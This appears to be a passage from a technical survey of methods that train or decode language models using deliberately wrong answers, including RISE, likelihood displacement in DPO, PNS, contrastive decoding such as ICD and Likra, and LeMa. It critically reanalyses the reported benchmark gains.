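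### RISE: changing about ten tokens

In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) started from real mistakes, as Cao and Wang had done for summaries. They had GPT-4o find the first error in each wrong MATH solution by Qwen2-7B. About 60% of these errors were calculation errors, and about 75% were slips within a single step. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 46.

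RISE injects five types of slip. In the problem about Natalia's clips, they could look like this:

- A calculation error: 48 / 2 = 26.
- A wrong substitution: 84 / 2 in place of 48 / 2.
- An omitted term: a total of 48, without the May sales.
- A wrong order: 2 / 48 in place of 48 / 2.
- A wrong symbol: 48 − 24 in place of 48 + 24.

In RISE, the model first answers each of about 9,000 problems five times. For problems it got both right and wrong, RISE pairs one correct solution with one incorrect one. The same model then edits each step of the correct solution, following a prompt to introduce a given type of error without mentioning it. Each edit changes only around ten tokens. A filter discards any edited step whose edit distance from the original is too large, where edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. For each problem,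 Qwen2 trains on the sampled pair and one edited step, and Llama 3.1 on the pair and three edited steps.

The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RISE}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_\theta<0]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ is the usual DPO loss on the sampled pair. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ is a DPO loss on a single step, for which the log-ratio is

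$$r_\theta(x,y_i)=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y^+_{<i})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y^+_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct or edited step, and $y^+_{<i}$ are the correct steps before it. The loss therefore compares only "48 / 2 = 24 clips" with "48 / 2 = 26 clips", not the rest of the solution. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$, with weight $\lambda = 0.05$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct text. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[r_\theta<0]$ switches it on only when the correct text has become less likely than under the reference model.

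This procedure doesn't check that each edit introduces an error. Xu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a number or symbol makes a solution wrong. That is usually true, but a model told to swap two terms could turn 48 + 24 into 24 + 48, and DPO would then train the model against a correct step.

### What the edits add

RISE raised Qwen2-7B's MATH score from 52.2 to 59.9. The table shows how much of that gain is possible with other training on the same problems.

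| Training of Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| Sampled pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| RISE without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 |
| RISE with errors of unspecified type | 88.3 | 59.7 |
| RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 |

Most of the 7.7-point gain is possible without injected errors. Sampled pairs alone produce a gain of 6.0 points, and supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions, without negatives, produces 6.9. The injected errors therefore add between 0.8 and 1.7 points. For comparison, a score near 60% on MATH's 5,000 test problems has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

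Naming the type of error in the prompt made almost no difference. A prompt that simply asked for an error led to a score of 59.7. Runs dominated by one type of error scored between 58.6 and 59.0, so variety may help a little. Qwen2-7B's scores fell as Xu and colleagues edited more steps per problem.

The gains are smaller for better models. Qwen2-72B's MATH score rose from 68.8 to 69.8, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 65.0 to 66.4. Neither solved any more of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Xu and colleagues say that models fail there for reasons other than slips. RISE raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH score from 74.4 to 75.1, and sampled pairs alone raised it to 75.0. The smaller gains fit the theory behind the method, since a model that makes few slips has little to gain from training against them.

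RISE's best results are outside mathematics. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the correct solutions lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 43.9 to 31.1. It also lowered the share of cells the model filled in correctly in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, from 21.5% to 12.5%. After RISE, these scores were 47.5 and 23.2%. Training that includes negatives therefore seems to preserve a model's other abilities much better than fine-tuning on correct solutions alone. The evidence that edited steps improve those abilities is weaker. Qwen2-7B's HumanEval gain amounts to six more problems out of 164, and its score on MBPP, another programming test, rose by only 0.2 points. With RISE, Llama-3.1-8B's HumanEval score rose from 60.3 to 67.6, but its ZebraLogic cell score fell from 13.5% to 12.0%. Training on sampled pairs alone had already raised its HumanEval score to 65.2.

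### How both answers can become less likely

RISE includes the likelihood term because training on near-identical pairs can make both answers less likely. The DPO loss can fall even when this happens, since it measures only the gap between the two answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, for example, log-ratios of −1 for the correct answer and −5 for the flawed one give a loss of 0.513, down from 0.693 at the start. The lost probability has gone to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

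In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" and produced it with a single question and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to answer "No" rather than "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point during training, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

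This can happen because of how a model chooses words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and has another list for every token. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It then converts all the scores into probabilities. A DPO update on this pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including that both are refusals to agree.

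In a made-up example, each token has two numbers, which stand roughly for agreement and mildness. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.2, 1.2), so the hidden state moves by that amount.

| Token | Its numbers | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.2) | +0.04 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Never | (−1.2, −1) | −1.44 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (1, 0.5) | +0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

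"No" has moved further ahead of "Never", which is all that the loss measures. It has still become less likely, while "Yes" has doubled.

In longer responses, the correct and flawed versions usually return to the same words after an injected error. For example, training raises the probability of "clips" after "48 / 2 = 24" and lowers it after "48 / 2 = 26". The model's hidden states at those two points are probably almost the same, so lowering one probability tends to lower the other.

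Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. They call it CHES, for centered hidden embedding similarity:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add operation above, and the last term applies that operation to $H^+$ and itself. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores.

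Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same test, although earlier work had suggested it would. This result is relevant to RISE, which uses edit distance to select very close pairs, but it doesn't show that those pairs are safe from displacement. Different models wrote the UltraFeedback answers independently, so few UltraFeedback pairs are likely to be as close as an original step and its edited version.

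Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to other wordings of the same answer. But when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, displacement cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO often lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another.

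Displacement may also be particularly harmful in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO reduced scores on mathematics and reasoning. One reason it gives is that only a few responses to such questions are correct. But a correct solution can be worded in many ways, so a drop in the probability of one wording doesn't prove that the model is right less often. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the preferred responses in a test set also lost probability, so the effect is not confined to the pairs a model trains on.

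Absurd negatives have a different problem. When training pushes down one token on its own, the scores of all the other tokens rise in proportion to how likely each already is, so the most likely token gains most, whether it is right or wrong. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, a term from Ren and Sutherland, and traces the problem to rejected responses that are already extremely unlikely. Pushing them down further teaches the model little about which answer is better but still shifts probability, so a developer can't avoid displacement simply by choosing cruder errors.

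### Remedies for displacement

The simplest remedy is to add a fine-tuning term for the correct answer, as RISE does. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on a loss of this kind. The rejected answers' reward, which measures how far their likelihood moved from the reference model's, fell to −14.2, while the preferred answers' reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05. But the paper has no run without the term, so the preferred answers might have held steady anyway. In RISE, removing the term lowered the MATH score by only half a point. Either displacement was mild there or it did little damage, but Xu and colleagues don't report the likelihoods needed to tell which.

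Another remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate more than adding a fine-tuning term did. But anyone who wants to train on near misses may lose them by filtering out similar pairs.

Other researchers change the training method. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of distance from the reference model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the token scores shift a little. Many such variants now exist, and it's not clear that they're worth using. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after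 a correction for multiple comparisons.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the difficult pairs, whose two answers are close in quality, but train on them differently. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels by the gap between the two answers' quality ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5. It then fine-tunes the model on only the preferred answers from the other 7,387 pairs. MixDPO did better than ordinary DPO on three tests in which a language model judges the answers.

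This looks like evidence against training on near misses, and two other papers offer similar evidence. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that training on overly difficult pairs lowered win rates by 9.4%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no learning signal when the preferred and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution, and argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits the result.

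But a pair can be difficult for different reasons. In UltraFeedback, when two answers have similar ratings, the rejected one may be just as good. In RISE, the two steps have similar wording, but one is clearly worse because it says that half of 48 is 26. The findings on small gaps show that ambiguous labels are harmful, but they don't show that small, definite errors are.

### PNS: wrong solutions that look right

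PNS avoids near-identical wording, because its error-producing model writes each wrong solution from scratch. With the default settings of Di and colleagues, the reversed GRPO reward for a response $y$ is

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}1+0.5\,q(y)+0.5\,c(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is well formed and its answer is wrong}\\ 0.5\,c(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is well formed and its answer is right}\\ -1 & \text{if } y \text{ is badly formed}\end{cases}$$

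Both $q$ and $c$ range from 0 to 1. Di and colleagues get $q$ from a reward model they trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They get $c$ from a language model that checks whether the reasoning is relevant, supports its conclusion, follows the instructions and avoids repetition. A well-formed incorrect solution therefore scores between 1 and 2, and a correct one scores at most 0.5.

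A well-formed response must put its reasoning and final answer in the required places, and a judge must find real mathematical work in it. Di and colleagues also limit the reward model's raw scores to the range from −3.5 to +3.5 and round each one to the nearest of 11 fixed values, because the model in training could otherwise learn to exploit tiny differences between scores.

In Di and colleagues' example, the reward model scored the PNS solution +3.34, the correct solution +3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. Across a larger sample, PNS solutions mostly scored above zero and ordinary wrong ones mostly below. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the PNS model was trained to score highly on this same reward model and may have done so partly by producing errors that the reward model misses. In a separate test, the reward model picked the correct solution out of a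 pair only 81% of the time. A judge that wasn't used in training would give a fairer measure of how convincing the solutions are.

PNS also changes the kind of error. An automatic classifier found that ordinary wrong solutions mostly contain errors of logic, such as a false premise, while PNS solutions mostly contain errors of knowledge, such as a misapplied theorem in an otherwise coherent argument. Those knowledge errors are quite different from the arithmetic slips in RISE.

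Di and colleagues then use the solutions as rejected responses in DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. They start from models that have already been trained with reinforcement learning (RL) using GRPO. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
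| None | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| RL | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| RL, then DPO against sampled wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO against solutions from a model trained with only a language-model judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| RL, then DPO against PNS solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Di and colleagues' results don't support their headline claim that PNS scores an average of 2.03 points higher than models trained by reinforcement learning. In their published averages, Qwen2.5-7B goes from 39.43 after reinforcement learning to 39.89 after PNS, a gain of 0.46. The gap of 2.03 is between PNS and the version fine-tuned on wrong solutions. The published averages also divide the sum of seven scores by eight. The table above divides by seven, which makes the gains over reinforcement learning 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points.

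Gains this small could easily be noise. Qwen2.5-7B's largest gains were 4.8 points on a set of school science questions and 3.7 points on AIME 2024 (about one more problem solved out of 30). Its score fell 3.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

DPO with PNS solutions as the rejected responses beat DPO with sampled wrong solutions on all three models, by 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points. Training against the sampled solutions left every model worse than it had been after reinforcement learning. The training settings may be part of the reason. Di and colleagues use a learning rate 20 times RISE's and no likelihood term, and they don't report whether the correct solutions became less likely. If that displacement caused the losses, PNS may simply have caused less of it.

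They also tested parts of the reward separately, starting from Qwen2.5-7B without reinforcement learning. PNS raised the average on the five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the reward-model score, which makes solutions convincing, the average was 32.3, worse than no training. This is the most direct support for the claim that plausibility matters, but keeping the score and skipping the rounding also gave 32.3, so an implementation detail had as large an effect as the main idea. Removing the reward for a wrong answer did by far the most harm, lowering the average to 27.0, because the "wrong" solutions could then be correct.

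### DiARC: near misses in grid puzzles

*DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested training against near misses on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Only one grid is right, so nobody has to judge which answer is better.

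Yang and colleagues made wrong grids in three ways. The most widely used alters the correct grid directly, such as by shifting everything sideways, thickening the shapes or adding specks of random color. Another takes a program that solves the puzzle and reverses one part of its rule. In the third, GPT-5.4 rewrites an individual puzzle's rule to be as close to its opposite as possible. They then ran DPO on models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on correct grids, using the wrong grids as rejected responses.

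DPO raised scores by an average of 2.48 points over three models and six sets of puzzles. On the original set, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 59.4 to 61.5 and Qwen3-4B from 96.3 to 97.0. The average somewhat overstates the gain because, for each model and puzzle set, it uses the result from whichever kind of wrong grid scored best. About 44% of the total gain comes from one set, ARCcommunity, which seems to have only 46 test puzzles, judging by the steps between its scores.

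The comparison between kinds of wrong grid is more informative. Changing the outlines of shapes gave an average gain of 2.04 points, coarser block edits 1.83, shifting the whole grid 1.78 and random perturbation 1.66. Random perturbation leaves a grid very close to the correct one cell by cell, but with specks that no sensible rule would produce, while a shifted grid looks orderly but has many wrong cells. Neither did much worse than the other kinds, which suggests that a wrong grid doesn't have to be plausible or close to the correct one to be useful in training, at least on puzzles like these.

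### How wrong should a negative be?

RISE and PNS both assume that models learn more from subtle errors than from obvious ones. SeaPO's severity test seems to contradict this, since prompts for major errors gave a better average than prompts for minor ones. But the findings may not conflict, because Rao and colleagues defined severity by the number of errors, with few for "minor" and many for "major". By that definition, an answer with many convincing mistakes would count as major, and an answer with one ridiculous mistake would count as minor. Their mathematics results are also inconclusive, as minor errors did slightly better than major ones on MATH (57.3 to 56.6) but clearly worse on GSM8K (64.4 to 70.8).

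An experiment could separate the two by varying the number of errors and their plausibility independently. With the clips problem, the four kinds of flawed response might look like this:

| | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 48 / 2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 62 | 48 / 2 = 26, then 48 + 26 = 64 |
| Absurd | 48 / 2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 5 | 48 / 2 = 900, then 48 + 900 = 5 |

In both plausible sums, the mistake is a failure to carry a ten, which a person might also make. If plausibility matters, training on the top row should produce better models than training on the bottom row, whatever the number of errors. If severity matters, the right-hand column should do better than the left.

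All four groups would need the same correct solutions, and flawed responses of similar length. A checker should confirm that every flawed response is wrong, and a model that didn't help write them should rate how convincing they are. Two errors change more of the text than one, so the one-error responses should include some harmless rewording to make up the difference. The training itself has to be identical, as in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), which used the same starting model, number of steps, batch size and learning rate to compare selected negatives with random ones.

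Displacement could still distort the result, because training may lower the probability of the correct solutions more in some groups than in others. The experimenters should track that probability and run each group with and without a likelihood term. If a group does badly only without the term, the problem is the loss and not the errors. They would also need several random seeds, since the disputed differences are often only a point or two. For comparison, they would need a model fine-tuned on the correct solutions alone, which in RISE came within a point of the full method on MATH.

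## Subtracting a model trained on wrong answers

Displacement is a risk because preference training changes the same model that will later write the answers. A developer can avoid it by leaving that model's parameters unchanged and training a second model to imitate wrong answers, which takes only ordinary supervised fine-tuning. As the original model writes, the developer uses the second model's probabilities to make the words a misinformed model would choose less likely. PNS also trains a separate model to be wrong, but uses it only to write rejected responses for DPO.

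The underlying technique is contrastive decoding (decoding is the step that picks each token from a model's probabilities). *LightReasoner* (2025) explains that the original 2022 version runs a large "expert" model alongside a smaller "amateur" from the same family and chooses each token using the difference between their log-probabilities. A token that is likely only under the expert therefore scores higher than one that is likely under both models.

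### Induce-then-Contrast Decoding

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, replaced the amateur with a model trained on false statements. Their method, Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), starts by having ChatGPT make true text false, for example by changing a conference's location from Bangkok to Singapore. For question answering, they used 10,000 false answers from HaluEval, a public dataset that ChatGPT produced in a similar way. For biographies, they told ChatGPT to rewrite 3,500 from Wikipedia, changing every fact except whom each one was about.

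They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on these falsehoods. When the original model writes, both models read the text so far, and each candidate for the next token, $x_t$, gets a score:

$$F(x_t)=\beta\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{weak}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under the original model, $p_{\text{weak}}$ is its probability under the model trained on falsehoods, and $\beta$ is the weight given to the original model. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

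Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many times the basketball player Derrick Rose has won the NBA's award for most valuable player. The answer is one. With made-up probabilities and $\beta=1$, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Original model | Weak model | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.10 | +1.39 | 0.76 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.29 | 0.14 |
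| Three | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.69 | 0.10 |

The original model would have answered "two". After the subtraction, the answer is "one", because "one" is four times as likely under the original model as under the weak model. This depends on the weak model being wrong about Derrick Rose, although its training data may never have mentioned him. If the weak model happened to favor "one", the subtraction would make the right answer less likely.

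The subtraction can also promote nonsense. Suppose the word "purple" has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.000001 under the weak one. Its ratio of 100 would rank it above all three numbers. ICD therefore uses a plausibility filter that discards any token whose probability under the original model is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a token in this example needs a probability of at least 0.045. Zhang and colleagues used that setting for biographies, with $\beta=2$. For multiple-choice questions, they set $\beta$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0, which turns the filter off.

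### How much of the gain comes from the falsehoods

ICD raised Llama2-7B-Chat's MC1 score on TruthfulQA by 8.7 points. The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues subtracted other models instead.

| Model subtracted from Llama2-7B-Chat | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 54.6 |
| The same model, told to give false information | 37.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Base, with no further training | 41.8 | 60.4 |
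| A model trained on 294 real errors | 39.2 | 59.3 |
| A model trained on 1,000 ChatGPT-written errors | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| A model trained on 10,000 ChatGPT-written errors | 46.3 | 69.1 |

Subtracting Llama2-7B-Base, without first training it on false statements, produces nearly half of the MC1 gain. Base is the model before chat training, so subtracting it amplifies whatever that training added, including any emphasis on honesty. Zhang and colleagues also built their weak model from Base, so ICD gets some of this benefit in addition to the effect of the falsehoods.

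The paper describes the number of false samples as small, but subtracting a model trained on 1,000 falsehoods worked less well than subtracting the unmodified Base model. Training on the 294 real errors, which were Llama2-7B-Chat answers that human checkers had marked as false, worked about as well as training on 1,000 falsehoods written by ChatGPT. Real errors may therefore help more per example, though both gains are under two points.

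Training the weak model on 10,000 falsehoods produces a large and fairly general effect. Subtracting a 7-billion-parameter weak model raised Llama2-70B-Chat's MC1 score from 37.7 to 51.0. Ordinary contrastive decoding, with Llama2-7B-Chat as the amateur, lowered the score from 37.7 to 33.7. Evidently, a model that is weaker overall doesn't always make the errors that subtraction is meant to remove.

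*DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains the weak model on true sentences but suppresses the words that contain the answer, so that its errors aren't limited to the kinds ChatGPT writes. This raised Llama2-7B-Chat's average across the TruthfulQA scores MC1, MC2 and MC3 from 40.1 to 53.2. However, the average was still 49.8 with the suppression strength set to zero, where, according to the paper, the weak model behaves like an ordinary language model. About three-quarters of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the part of the training meant to make the weak model wrong.

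DHI's lead over ICD is also doubtful. Guo and colleagues list ICD's MC1 score as 40.5, but Zhang and colleagues originally reported 46.3. With the original results, DHI's lead in average score shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.0.

### Likra: one head for right answers, one for wrong

Hamdan and Yuret's model, Likra, provides better evidence that wrong answers themselves are useful. The name is short for likelihood ratio. Likra adds two small sets of parameters, called heads, to the same base model. The positive head trains on questions with correct answers and the negative head on questions with wrong ones, both by ordinary imitation. To answer a multiple-choice question, Likra scores every option $a$ for the question $q$ and picks the highest:

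$$\text{score}(a)=\mathcal{L}^{+}(a\mid q)-w\,\mathcal{L}^{-}(a\mid q)$$

$\mathcal{L}^{+}$ and $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ are the option's log-likelihoods under the positive and negative heads, and $w$ is the weight of the negative head. The subtraction is the same as in ICD, but applied to complete answers instead of single tokens. Accuracy peaked when $w$ was about 0.9 to 1.

Hamdan and Yuret tested Likra on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best continuation of a short text.

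| Model | Test | Before training | Positive head only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

The two kinds of training also have very different learning curves. Each doubling of the number of correct answers raised Mistral-7B's ARC score by less than one point on average, but going from 64 to 128 wrong answers raised it by nearly 15 points with only eight more updates. That few wrong answers can hardly teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret argue that the base model already had the knowledge and the negative head made it usable. They also found that correct training examples were almost unnecessary. When they replaced the positive head with the untrained base model, the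 score made a similar jump and still ended far above what training on correct answers alone achieved.

They also compared three sources of wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the answer is table salt, the negative head could train on:

- a near miss, which is another option from the same question, such as "salt water";
- an irrelevant answer from a different ARC question, such as "reduce the energy requirements";
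- unrelated text from another benchmark, such as "is playing the piano".

Near misses worked best, but even unrelated text raised the score to about 70, from 66.3 for the positive head alone. One possible reason is that some options score well simply because their wording is common, and subtracting almost any second model cancels part of that advantage. That effect would account for about a quarter of what near misses add to the positive head, so most of Likra's gain seems to depend on plausible wrong answers.

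To see why, Hamdan and Yuret measured how the likelihood of answers to test questions changed under each head. The positive head made correct answers more likely but hardly reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. The negative head made plausible wrong answers much more likely and correct answers less likely, even though its fine-tuning data contained no correct answers. It had therefore learned something that separates correct answers from plausible wrong ones on questions it hadn't trained on.

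The negative head might be learning the style of wrong options rather than what makes them false. The wrong options in training and testing come from the same benchmark, and the people or programs that invent them may phrase them in recognizable ways. A head that learned this style could score well without any better grasp of science. Training it on ARC's wrong options and testing it on wrong answers from a different source would help settle this.

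### Does the gain survive in written answers?

Likra can only choose between answers that someone supplies. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that generating text with two heads is difficult, and suggest using Likra to check answers instead.

ICD's gains are smaller when it generates text. Zhang and colleagues had Llama2-7B-Chat write biographies and scored them with FActScore, which splits a biography into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia. With ICD, the share of correct claims rose from 63.8% to 66.3%. In one biography, ICD corrected the birth year of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov from 1904 to 1900. The model declined most of the 500 requests with or without ICD, so the result is based on about 180 biographies, and there is no margin of error. DHI reached 68.1% while answering slightly more requests, so it didn't gain by refusing the harder ones.

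The same experiment provides the best reason not to fine-tune the original model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it directly on 3,500 true biographies, its share of correct claims fell to 28.7%. It answered 99.5% of requests, up from 37.5%, and made up facts it hadn't learned. ICD also had little effect on general knowledge, lowering the MMLU score from 46.4 to 46.0.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Sun had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write its own answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions, and another language model judged whether each was truthful and informative. Contrastive decoding raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 69% to 61%, and the share that were both truthful and informative went from 59% to 57%. As Sun increased the weight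 of the subtraction from 0.1 to 2.0, informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, with no clear change in truthfulness. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious, not more accurate. A multiple-choice test can easily miss this problem because the model has to pick one of the answers offered.

The samples were small, with only 50 questions in most settings, and Sun tested ordinary contrastive decoding, not ICD. But the results show why a truthfulness score needs to be paired with a measure of informativeness.

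*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), a study of models that read images, found that the plausibility filter accounted for nearly all the improvement from contrastive decoding. The filter removes unlikely tokens, which makes random sampling behave almost like always choosing the most likely token, and that alone raised scores. This casts less doubt on ICD, because Zhang and colleagues' baseline already chose the most likely token, and they turned the filter off for TruthfulQA.

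### Keeping only one model

Running two models takes more compute than running one. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that ICD doesn't slow the model down, since the two can run in parallel, but they also report that latency rises by about 1.6 times. ICD also needs more memory when the weak model and the original have different underlying parameters, as Base and Chat do.

Subtracting parameters instead of token scores leaves only one model to run. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on toxic text and subtracted the resulting change in parameters from the original model. Afterward, 1.8% of the model's outputs were toxic, compared with 4.2% after subtracting a random change.

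Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, tried to avoid subtracting general writing ability along with the falsehoods. They fine-tuned one set of added parameters on normal responses and another on untruthful ones written by ChatGPT. For each pair of matching rows in the two parameter matrices, they treated the direction halfway between the rows as general ability. They removed that component from the untruthful row and subtracted the remainder from the normal row. With the best settings, the share of LLaMA-7B's written TruthfulQA answers that ChatGPT judged true rose from 31.3% to 34.6% with one training set, but only from 25.0% to 25.5% with another.

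Researchers can also make the comparison during training and then discard the extra models. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on a math model's own correct solutions and another on its wrong ones. Tokens that are likely only under the second model probably lead to a wrong answer, so their method, cDPO, gives those tokens more weight in the rejected response. In one example the harmful token is "owed", and the model usually gets the right answer if it writes "paid" instead.

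cDPO averaged 77.2 on GSM8K across three models, compared with 70.5 for plain DPO and 75.4 for DPO with an added likelihood term, which RISE also uses to counter displacement. However, cDPO used twice the learning rate of the other methods, which may explain some of its small lead over DPO with the likelihood term.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, don't train a wrong model at all. The model in training writes a solution, and two frozen copies of the starting model then assign probabilities to its tokens. One copy sees only the problem. The other also sees an instruction to reason badly, for example by being careless. The penalty on each token is

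$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_{\text{careless}}-p_{\text{plain}})}{2-p_\theta}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the token's probability under the model in training. A token gets a penalty only if the bad instruction made it more likely, which spares most ordinary grammar and punctuation. A second term keeps the model close to its starting point. Without it, training collapsed partway through.

Qwen3-4B gained an average of 7.5 points on seven mathematics benchmarks, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 23.8 to 35.8. But the method worked nearly as well when Pei and colleagues replaced the instruction to be careless with irrelevant Wikipedia articles. This isn't a neutral comparison, because an irrelevant article may distract a model and worsen its reasoning. A fairer control would be an instruction to reason carefully. If pushing the model away from a copy given that instruction also raised its scores, the benefit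 couldn't come from avoiding bad reasoning.

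## Showing the error with its correction or a label

Rejection and subtraction push a model away from wrong text without indicating what is wrong with it. A DPO pair labels one response as worse than the other, but the model has to infer from the wording which part made it worse. Some researchers argue that models learn more from an error if the training data labels it as an error, points to the faulty step and shows how to fix it.

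The correction or label is text, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning can use it. Because this training doesn't lower the probability of a rejected response, it avoids the main cause of displacement. The difficulty is showing the model an error without teaching it to write that error.

### LeMa: a wrong solution and its correction

An, Ma and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* by putting the error in the prompt. Their method, LeMa, starts with wrong solutions from several models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then identifies the first wrong step, explains the mistake and rewrites the solution from that point.

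In one of their problems, Courtney has three jars of marbles. The first holds 80, the second holds twice as many, and the third holds a quarter as many as the first. The wrong solution adds 160 and 20 to get 180. GPT-4 identifies step 3 as the mistake, explains that the step leaves out the first jar, and redoes the sum to get 260.

During fine-tuning in LeMa, the model receives the question and the wrong solution, but the loss covers only the correction, so the model isn't trained to write the wrong solution. LeMa mixes these examples with normal solutions, about 12,500 corrections to 32,000 solutions for GSM8K. At test time, the model solves each problem without correcting anything.

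An and colleagues keep a correction if it reaches the right final answer, so some of the corrections they keep may have poor explanations. They read 50 corrections and found that four named the wrong step or gave an unreasonable explanation.

| Model | GSM8K, normal solutions | GSM8K, LeMa | MATH, normal solutions | MATH, LeMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4 | 83.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 76.2 | 77.9 | 19.7 | 20.8 |
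| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8 | 71.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9 | 65.7 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.6 | 54.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 |

Every score went up, but LeMa also had more data. An and colleagues therefore added the corrected solution from each correction to the normal set, so that both sets had about 45,000 examples. LeMa still did better on GSM8K for all five models except LLaMA-2-7B.

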